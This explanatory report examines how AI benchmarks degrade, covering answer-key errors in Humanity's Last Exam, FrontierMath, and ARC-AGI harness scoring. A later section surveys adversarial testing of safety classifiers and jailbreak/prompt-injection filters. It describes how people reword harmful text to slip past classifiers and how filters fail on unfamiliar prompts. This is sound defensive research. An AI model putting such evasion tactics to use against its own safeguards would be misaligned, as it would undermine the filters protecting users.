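A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because its answer key is wrong. The screening step keeps both kinds of question, so it raises the share with wrong keys.

Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, of which 5%, or 500, have a wrong key. The models correctly answer 80% of the 9,500 sound questions, which leaves 1,900. A question with a wrong key gets through unless a model happens to give the same wrong answer. If that happens 5% of the time, 475 of the 500 survive. The models have now approved 2,375 questions, and 475 of them, or 20%, have wrong keys. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

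P(wrong key | models fail) = (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.20.

The problem gets worse as models improve, even if contributors are no more careless than before. If models could answer 95% of the sound questions, only 475 of those would remain, and half of the approved questions would have wrong answer keys.

Human review can remove some of the wrong answer keys. If reviewers caught half of the 475 wrong keys in the first example, about 11% of the final keys would be wrong. In Adversarial NLI, an example entered the test set only if other people agreed with its label. Humanity's Last Exam required less of its reviewers. They were not expected to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, and few graduate-level problems can be checked that quickly.

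### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, checked the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

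The organisers' own estimates are lower. They had experts examine a sample of 200 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and then had experts examine another 200. The experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the second sample. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. Phan and colleagues prefer the lower figure because a reviewer may not know the old paper that proves an answer right. They also let the question writers respond to objections, which may explain much of the gap between 18% and 29%. But even 15.4% of the test is about 385 questions, enough to hide the difference between two strong models.

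*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to repair the whole test. The team, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used outside experts, several models and its own reviewers. It approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. About half the questions that failed the first check had valid answers, and many of the faults were in the written solutions, which do not affect a model's score.

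The table shows how the repairs changed the scores of four models. The "faulty" questions are those whose wording or answer was wrong.

| Model | All questions, original (%) | All questions, repaired (%) | Faulty questions, original (%) | Faulty questions, repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
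| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

For every model, the gain across all questions is about 26% of the gain on the faulty ones. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, about 26% of the test must have been faulty.

The repaired questions were also easier than the others. Grok 4.1 answered 43% of them correctly, compared with about 24% of the rest. The Bayes example predicts this, because sound questions were included only if they were too hard for the models in 2024, while a wrong key let in even easy questions.

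The difference may have other causes. Some of the 689 unsettled questions may still have wrong answer keys, which would lower scores on the rest of the test. Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers to find mistakes and propose repairs, so the new keys may favour the kind of answers models give. Two of the eight models they tested were Alibaba's own.

Some repairs are a matter of judgement. One question concerned a method of speeding up text generation in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target would accept if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was a rate below 1, because graphics processors make slightly different rounding errors in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value, though an engineer who has measured the rate in practice might prefer the original answer.

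In September 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reported that the grader had rejected a model's answers to 98 of the test's 230 physics questions. Experts attributed 86 of these rejections to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, this one started from a model's failures, but it shows that physics scores had come to measure mainly the test's own faults.

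Phan and colleagues promised a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the original exam among its legacy tests and used a test called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

### FrontierMath's private problems

Anyone can download the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so they can end up in training data. Epoch AI tried to prevent this with FrontierMath, which it launched in late 2024. Over 70 mathematicians contributed new problems, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), and Epoch kept the problems unpublished.

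According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an account by one of the problem writers, every answer is a single exact number of some 20 digits or more. A program can check such a number instantly, and a random guess has practically no chance of being right. Checking proofs takes far more expert time, so the rival project FirstProof releases its problems in batches of only ten.

This format doesn't check whether the reasoning was sound. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites evidence that language models often reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. A long answer rules out a lucky guess, but a model could still compute a few small cases, spot a pattern and extrapolate it without proving that it holds.

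FrontierMath's first three tiers have about 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. Models solved about 2% of them at launch and between 10% and 25% within months of the tiers' completion in March 2025. Tier 4 is harder. Its writers aimed for problems that a professional mathematician would work on or give to a collaborator or an exceptionally gifted graduate student.

When FrontierMath's Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which the company rounds to 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. That month, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the model had then solved the only problem no AI system had yet solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

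These two scores come from different versions of the test, and corrections to the problems can raise scores even if the models have not improved. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which has 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

But they cannot account for much of this rise. Suppose that 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right. A perfect model would have scored 58%, and the early score of 5% would have been about 9% of what was achievable. Most of the rise from 9% to 97.6% would remain unexplained.

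The revision shows a disadvantage of keeping questions secret. FutureHouse, Alibaba and the physicists could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. Outsiders had to wait for Epoch to find the faults in FrontierMath, and the correction came about a year and a half after the first scores.

### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a test on which it competes with other companies. People who learned of this worried that OpenAI could see the problems and train on them. *Thinking Machines* reports that Epoch and OpenAI responded publicly, saying they had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems and that Epoch relied on a withheld subset for unbiased testing.

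Outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept a verbal agreement. A ban on training also does not stop a developer with access from tuning towards the score, which a competitor without access could not do.

The withheld subset is the better protection. If OpenAI had trained on or tuned towards the other problems, its models should do noticeably worse on the subset. Checking this requires separate scores for the two groups, and because Tier 4 has only a few dozen problems, the comparison could detect only a large effect there.

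### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system handles new kinds of problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid.

Suppose the first grid in each example pair contains outlines drawn in grey squares, and in the second grid the inside of each outline has turned yellow. The new grid has two closed outlines and one with a gap. A person would probably colour the inside of the two closed outlines yellow and leave the third alone. Knowing more facts would not help, and neither would remembering the answer to an earlier puzzle, because each puzzle has its own rule.

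Scores on the first version of ARC-AGI stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That year the ARC Prize competition offered $600,000 for passing 85%, and over 1,430 teams entered. The winner, under a limit on computing power, scored 55.5%.

The second version of ARC-AGI, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in one puzzle. The winner of that year's competition scored 24.0%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on version 1 and 90.4% on version 2.

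The best systems in the 2025 competition proposed a solution, checked it and refined it until it worked. They could do this because they could test a proposed rule immediately against the example pairs. For version 3, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, switched from static puzzles to interactive ones that also require exploration, planning and memory (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

Version 3 consists of small turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stresses that the player receives no instructions and is never told the objective. A player might press a control, see a coloured block move, and discover several turns later that the level ends when the block reaches a matching square. People with no preparation solved all 135 games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%.

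### How version 3 counts moves

A system could finish some of these games by trying every possible move, so the score depends on efficiency. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and a model needed 20, the model scored 25%. The foundation also planned to stop a model once it had used five times as many actions as the person, and finishing the level at that limit is worth 4%. Later levels count for more, and thinking between moves doesn't lower the score.

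A low score therefore does not mean that a model finished few games. In the newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto interpreted a score of 7.8% as solving fewer than one game in ten. But if all levels counted equally, a model that finished 31% of them using twice as many actions as the person would score about the same.

Scores rose quickly. The best score in the first published results was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5.5 then reached 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

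### Two scores for one model

On 3 September 2026, the foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves, much like the scaffolds used with SWE-bench.

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, so the model can continue its earlier line of thought. When the conversation becomes too long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

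The foundation ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Adapter score (%) | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
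| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Medium effort with the adapter scored almost 36 points higher than maximum effort on the Standard harness, and cost less. More effort also reduced the cost, because the model finished games in fewer actions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites 167 cases in which both harnesses led to a solution. In those cases, the model used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast.

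Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage, but later pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with preserved reasoning and compaction. This would be almost five times its official 7.8%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a tripling, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

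Chollet accepted much of the complaint. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, provided that developers report the settings and the cost. An experiment with Duke University shows why he ruled out benchmark-specific harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness designed for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's designers had solved the known game for the model, which had not learned to solve others.

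OpenAI's two settings contain no such hints, so 99.9% is a fair measure of what a customer could get from Astra. That score is a poor basis for ranking Astra against another company's model that ran without equivalent settings. The Standard harness is better for that, although a shared harness is not neutral either, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards it.

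### What each design delayed

| Test | Released | Early score (%) | Later score (%) | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.0 | 48.4 (February 2026) | 13 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5 | 97.6 (September 2026, corrected) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Below 20 until 2024 | 97.5 (July 2026) | About 7 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24.0 (2025 competition) | 90.4 (July 2026) | 16 months |
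| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37 | 62.7 or 99.9 (September 2026) | Under 6 months |

Screening questions against models guaranteed low initial scores on Humanity's Last Exam, but it didn't prevent later models from learning more or reasoning better. Errors in the answer key may have made the exam appear to remain difficult for longer than it did. If 26% of the questions are faulty and a model can match the key on only a few of them, its score will level off below 80% even if it answers every other question correctly.

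FrontierMath's secrecy made its answers hard to memorise, but a developer can still improve a model's mathematics by training it on other problems. The long numerical answers also suit training in which a program rewards a model for each correct result, because both the benchmark and the training need problems that a computer can mark.

ARC-AGI's first version lasted longest, probably because the language models of its first five years were poor at working out new rules. Version 3 changed the format, and scores fell back to almost zero until developers had models that could explore and plan. Once the format was public, developers also knew what to train their models to do. There was little time to do this for GPT-5.5 and its predecessors, but Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format had become public.

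### How much of the improvement is real

The best evidence that FrontierMath scores reflect real mathematical ability comes from work on unsolved problems, whose answers cannot have leaked. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open question about networks. Researchers at Google DeepMind, a competitor, cite OpenAI's AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A computer checks every step of a formally verified proof, which also answers the objection that a correct number may hide bad reasoning. OpenAI chose which successes to announce, so they don't show how often its models fail, but training on leaked FrontierMath problems alone could not have produced them.

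The foundation attributes the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning. It observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track what had happened. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the foundation calls this effectively human parity on the benchmark. He does not claim that the model can match people at everything, and parity on one benchmark would not show that. The September comparison is with the median player, while the launch rules used the second-best of ten. If the scoring baseline became easier in the same way, some of the rise since March would come from that change. But even a baseline twice as generous would only multiply the score on a finished level by four, which is far too little to explain the rise from 0.37% to 62.7%.

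The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private test of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Claude Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as two other leading models. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

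Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Such training can still teach a real skill, as with look-alike questions for LeaseTest, though the skill may apply to only one style of problem. The Witness results suggest that part of Claude Opus 5's gain was of this kind. Astra has no comparable result on an independent set of games, so it is harder to judge how far its skill extends.

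A strong score on difficult problems also doesn't show how reliable a model is on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a test of 544 simple prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family.

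Chance alone would produce most of that fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers in a row right about 89% of the time. But 73% of all the models' wrong answers involved visual perception, and more time to reason helped far less there than with text. ARC-AGI-3 reveals little of this weakness because its pictures are simple grids of coloured squares.

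## Safety classifiers tested on data they were not trained on

People who write harmful text can reword it until a safety classifier lets it through, so a classifier's score on text like its training data is a poor guide to how well it will work in practice. For a better estimate, researchers have asked people to try to fool the classifier and have tested it on text from sources not included in its training data.

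### Offensive messages in rounds

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) started with a version of BERT trained to spot offensive comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd workers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier would mark as safe. After every 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on everything collected so far.

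Workers could earn up to five points per session by fooling the classifier, with two tries for each point. They averaged 4.56 points in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. Requiring messages to fool the original as well made little difference, because fewer than 1% fooled the latest classifier but not the original.

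Workers also wrote 3,000 offensive messages without a classifier to fool. About 18% of these contained profanity, compared with under 3% of the adversarial messages in every round. Workers relied more on negation, figures of speech and general knowledge when they were trying to fool the classifier.

The table shows each classifier's F1 score for offensive messages. F1 combines the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags with the share of flagged messages that are offensive. If the classifier flags 60% of offensive messages and 80% of the messages it flags are offensive, F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 69%.

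| Test | Wikipedia training only | Plus ordinary messages | Plus adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero on the adversarial messages because every one of them had fooled it. Training on adversarial messages helped most against other adversarial messages, as in the question-answering experiments, and lowered scores by a few points elsewhere.

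The classifier did worse on Wikipedia comments because it raised more false alarms. After three rounds, it caught 86% of the offensive comments, up from 82%, but only 71% of the comments it flagged were offensive, down from 85%. Workers had written only offensive messages, and the harmless examples came from ordinary small talk, so the training data included few harmless messages that look offensive.

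In a fourth round, workers continued an existing conversation instead of writing a single message. In one example, a person says they love to read, and the reply is that reading the menu doesn't count, which is an insult only in context. The workers' average score rose to 2.89, although they faced the best classifier from the earlier rounds. The paper's appendix reports that 76.8% of messages in this round fooled both classifiers, which would imply a score of about 4.7, so the size of the setback is unclear. By either figure, much of the resistance built up over three rounds did not carry over to conversations.

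### Hateful sentences and their harmless counterparts

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) describe the hate-speech data that became one of Dynabench's first four tasks. They trained RoBERTa on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets, then had trained annotators write hateful entries and harmless lookalikes to fool it. Four rounds of data collection produced 41,255 entries, of which 54% were hateful.

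From the second round on, half of the entries were contrast examples. Annotators made each one by changing an existing entry as little as possible while reversing its label. They might turn an attack on an ethnic group into a complaint about the local council, or change the sentiment to get "It's wonderful having gay people round here". A classifier that reacts only to the mention of gay people will give both versions the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

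In the second round, the researchers also found that some annotators had reused one sentence pattern and changed only the group it named, which made the entries easy to classify once the classifier had learned the pattern. They banned such templates. The classifier also did well when the same annotators had written the training and test entries, but substantially worse on entries from other annotators, because it had partly learned the habits of about ten people. The researchers therefore took about half of each final test set from annotators whose work did not appear in the training data.

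In the first round, 54.7% of entries fooled the classifier, compared with 27.7% in the fourth. These rates are not strictly comparable, because annotators wrote the contrast examples without seeing the classifier's response, and the first round had no such examples. It is better to compare successive classifiers on the same entries. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries.

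| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Plus round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Plus round 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Plus round 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

None of these classifiers had trained on round 4. Training on round 1 doubled the score on the round 1 test but did not raise the score on the round 4 test. Adding round 2 raised the round 4 score by 14 points, and adding round 3 raised it by only one more. Contrast examples may explain the large gain from round 2, but annotators in that round also worked from a list of known weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers.

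Some of the remaining errors may be matters of opinion. Agreement between the people checking the labels fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By round 4, annotators were taking inspiration from real hateful websites and writing more of the subtle hostility that people disagree about.

### HateCheck

All of these tests came from the project that produced the training data. For an outside check, Vidgen and colleagues used *HateCheck*, a suite of short, deliberately clear examples. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created it because hate-speech datasets have systematic gaps and biases, so a held-out test from the same dataset can make a classifier look better than it is.

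HateCheck has 29 tests, each aimed at one ability. Eighteen cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats or slurs. The other 11 cover harmless text that resembles hate, such as a post that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The creators chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who worked for non-governmental organisations. A classifier that fails only one test has a specific weakness that an average score would hide.

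The classifier trained only on existing datasets got 60% of the 3,728 HateCheck examples right, less than the 69% it would have got by labelling every example hateful. After three rounds of new training data, accuracy was 95%. Röttger and colleagues had tested four models, of which Perspective, a commercial classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, did best with 77%. It classified 90% of the hateful examples correctly but only 48% of the harmless ones.

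The classifier retrained after round 1 had a milder form of the same problem. It scored 91% on hateful examples and 67% on harmless ones, and the original classifier had done better on the harmless ones. The final classifier scored 95% on hateful examples and 93% on harmless ones, so its improvement did not come from raising more false alarms.

HateCheck was not a fully independent test, however. Bertie Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem worked on both projects, and the weaknesses listed for annotators in round 2 resemble those that HateCheck tests. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. They found 21 matches between the two datasets after ignoring capitals and punctuation. These matches make up at most about 0.6% of HateCheck, far too little to explain the 35-point gain, but annotators could have written the same kinds of example in different words. In the terms used for LeaseTest, some of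 the new training data was look-alike data.

Even an independent score of 95% would be little evidence of how well a classifier handles hate that the suite leaves out. Vidgen and colleagues note that HateCheck can show only the absence of particular weaknesses. One gap was hate expressed with emoji, which Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) found in *HATEMOJI* that existing classifiers handled poorly. They started from a classifier trained on data from all four earlier rounds of adversarial data collection, ran three more and collected 5,912 examples. The resulting classifiers did much better with emoji and remained good at recognising hate in plain text.

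### A German replication

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages, with up to 27 tests in each. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider used the German tests to check whether adversarial rounds also work outside English.

Their dataset, GAHD, has 10,996 examples. The first seven annotators had only 30 hours each, so the researchers gave them a different source of material in each round:

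- In round 1, annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool the classifier.
- In round 2, they mostly checked machine translations of Vidgen and colleagues' English examples.
- In round 3, they checked newspaper sentences that the classifier had labelled as hate speech.
- In round 4, they wrote contrast examples for entries that the classifier had found difficult.

In the newspaper round, the classifier ran on text that rarely contains hate. It flagged only 8,056 of one million sentences (0.8%), yet more than 98% of the flagged sentences that annotators checked were false alarms. They checked 3,227, starting with those the classifier was most confident about, and only 48 counted as hate speech after an expert reviewed their decisions.

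Adding all four rounds to the training data raised macro F1 on GAHD's test set from 62% to 82%, and the gain on German HateCheck was about as large. The score on older test data from the web fell slightly. GAHD's test examples were a random sample, so many came from annotators whose other examples were in the training set. HateCheck is therefore the better evidence, although the translated English examples introduce some of the overlap already described.

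The HateCheck results also show that much of the original German classifier's apparent ability to recognise hate came from its tendency to flag any mention of minorities and other protected groups. It correctly labelled only 36% of neutral statements about these groups, compared with 94% after training on GAHD. Accuracy on posts that quote hate in order to condemn it rose from 29% to 70%.

To compare the rounds fairly, Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 examples to the older training data in each test. Examples from a single round changed accuracy on HateCheck by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, while a mix from all four rounds raised it by 9.8. The balance of labels may be part of the reason, since round 2 was mostly hateful and round 3 almost entirely harmless. But rounds 1 and 4 each had a balance similar to that of the mix and still helped far less, so variety probably mattered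 too.

### Time to find a failure

A classifier can become so reliable that an ordinary test produces too few mistakes to measure. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, which used a deliberately simple task. A language model continued short passages of fan fiction, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt. The researchers, most of them from Redwood Research, chose injuries as a stand-in for mistakes that a system must never make.

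The classifier was set so strictly that it also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This mattered little because the language model could write another, and evaluators liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. The same rejection rate would be a much bigger problem for a company filtering its customers' messages.

The researchers trained four versions of the classifier, adding a new kind of adversarial example each time. They tested all four on 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. Three versions missed two of these 2,447 passages and the other missed three. With two misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 0.01% and 0.3%, so the test could not show whether adversarial training had helped.

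A larger test would be expensive. The researchers would need about 60,000 passages with injuries to have a good chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 0.08% from one of 0.04%. At the rate injuries appear in their data, they would have to label about 2.4 million passages to find that many.

They instead measured how long contractors took to find a passage that fooled the classifier, both unaided and with software that suggested edits. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

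| Condition | Original classifier | After all adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the software | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the time. In the main comparison of the four versions, each contractor worked against a randomly chosen version each day without knowing which one, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the result.

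The remaining failures also seemed less serious. In a sample of ten passages that fooled the original classifier, the worst made clear that a character had lost a hand. The worst in a sample for the final version only implied that someone's father had died earlier. This comparison is suggestive but small, with one researcher rating the samples without knowing which version each passage had fooled.

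Time to failure can still improve when the ordinary error rate is too low to measure. Like Dynabench's error rates, it depends on who is searching for failures. Using the same software, the researchers found more serious failures than their contractors had, partly because they used different strategies. The ratio between two versions' times is therefore more informative than the number of minutes. Also, 26 minutes is not long for a system that must never fail, and Ziegler and colleagues do not claim that their classifier reached that standard.

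### Leaving out a whole dataset

Language models now receive other kinds of unwanted input. Some people ask directly for help with something harmful, while others write jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email. Developers usually train filters to catch all of these on a collection of existing datasets.

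Most tests of safety filters use held-out prompts from the same datasets the filters were trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the filters' scores, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% were malicious. The filters were simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

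The main measure was AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of malicious prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged. AUC equals the probability that the filter gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter gives 1.

In ordinary cross-validation, the tester randomly divides all the prompts into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been tested. With activations from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the filter's AUC was 0.996. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the tester trains on all the datasets but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUC was then 0.912, which means the filter put 8.8% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 0.4%.

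Pooling the scores may exaggerate the gap because a differently trained filter scores each left-out dataset, and a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing from one filter to another. The accuracy figures for single datasets avoid this problem and also show large drops. The table covers the six datasets with their own official test sets.

| Dataset | Malicious prompts (%) | Accuracy, same dataset in training (%) | Accuracy, dataset left out (%) |
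|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron emails | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Safeguard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences mean little, but samples from the same source are unlikely to differ by 20 points. Filters built on three other language models also did worse when a dataset was left out of training, with AUC falling by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

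### How a filter learns where a prompt came from

Suppose a developer trains a filter on 1,000 harmless office emails and 1,000 malicious role-play prompts. Only the emails have greetings and signatures, so the filter can classify every training example correctly by treating these as signs of harmlessness, without learning anything about malice. Cross-validation will not reveal the mistake, because the emails set aside for testing have greetings and signatures too. The filter will then miss malicious emails with greetings and signatures.

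Fomin's collection makes this shortcut easy. After two closely related datasets were merged, 6 of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and 5 only harmless ones, so knowing the dataset is enough to know the label in those 11. The datasets are also easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always naming the largest dataset.

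To see which features the filter relied on, Fomin compared its weights before and after removing each dataset. If feature j has weight wⱼ in the filter trained on everything and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ in the filter trained without dataset i, its retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is removed has a retention of 3%, so almost all of its apparent value came from that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention of 50% or less. The count falls to 7 under a stricter definition of a shortcut and rises to 28 under a looser one.

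This does not prove that shortcuts caused the drop in AUC. When Fomin removed the 14 features, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried similar information. Removing the information that best identified the datasets lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing the same amount of random information had almost no effect. Signs of a prompt's source and signs of malice therefore seem to overlap. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

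Half of the Jayavibhav prompts are malicious, so recognising the dataset cannot reveal the label, yet accuracy still fell by 25 points when the dataset was left out of training. The filter may have learned finer patterns within that dataset. Removing a dataset can also remove most of the training examples of one kind of attack, so some of the drop may come from having too few examples rather than from losing a shortcut. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation shows how well a filter does on an unfamiliar source, but it cannot separate these causes.

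Fomin works for Zenity, a security company that may benefit from the finding that common tests make filters look better than they are. Fomin presented the study at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference, and workshop papers usually receive lighter review than main conference papers. However, the datasets are public and Fomin released the code, so others can check the finding.

The commercial interest matters more for the study's comparison with existing filters. At similar rates of false alarms, Fomin's filter caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and Meta's LlamaGuard caught 28.9%. For direct harmful requests, LlamaGuard caught 97.4% and Fomin's filter caught 64.7%. A different mix of prompts could therefore reverse their overall ranking. Fomin also points out that fixed tests overstate how well filters resist people who adapt to them, and leaving a dataset out of training does not correct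 for that.

### Public and newly written prompts

Outsiders can rarely retrain a company's filter with one dataset left out, because they do not have the training data, but they can test it on newly written prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones.

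Young suggests that the filters may have overfitted to public benchmarks or even been trained on their prompts. Every filter scored lower on the new prompts, but the new set has a smaller share of harmless prompts. The counts that match the published accuracy figures are 500 harmless prompts out of 1,300 in the public set and 10 out of 145 in the new set. A filter that allowed everything would score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new set, a drop of almost 32 points without any overfitting.

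The last two columns of the table give estimates of how many harmful prompts each filter caught. These estimates assume that each filter handled the ten new harmless prompts as well as it handled harmless prompts overall.

| Filter | Public set score (%) | New set score (%) | Public harmful prompts caught (%) | New harmful prompts caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91 | 30 |
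| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1 | 41.5 | 85 | 38 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2 | 49.7 | 50 | 49 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 51.1 | 24.8 | 22 | 19 |
| A filter that allows everything | 38.5 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
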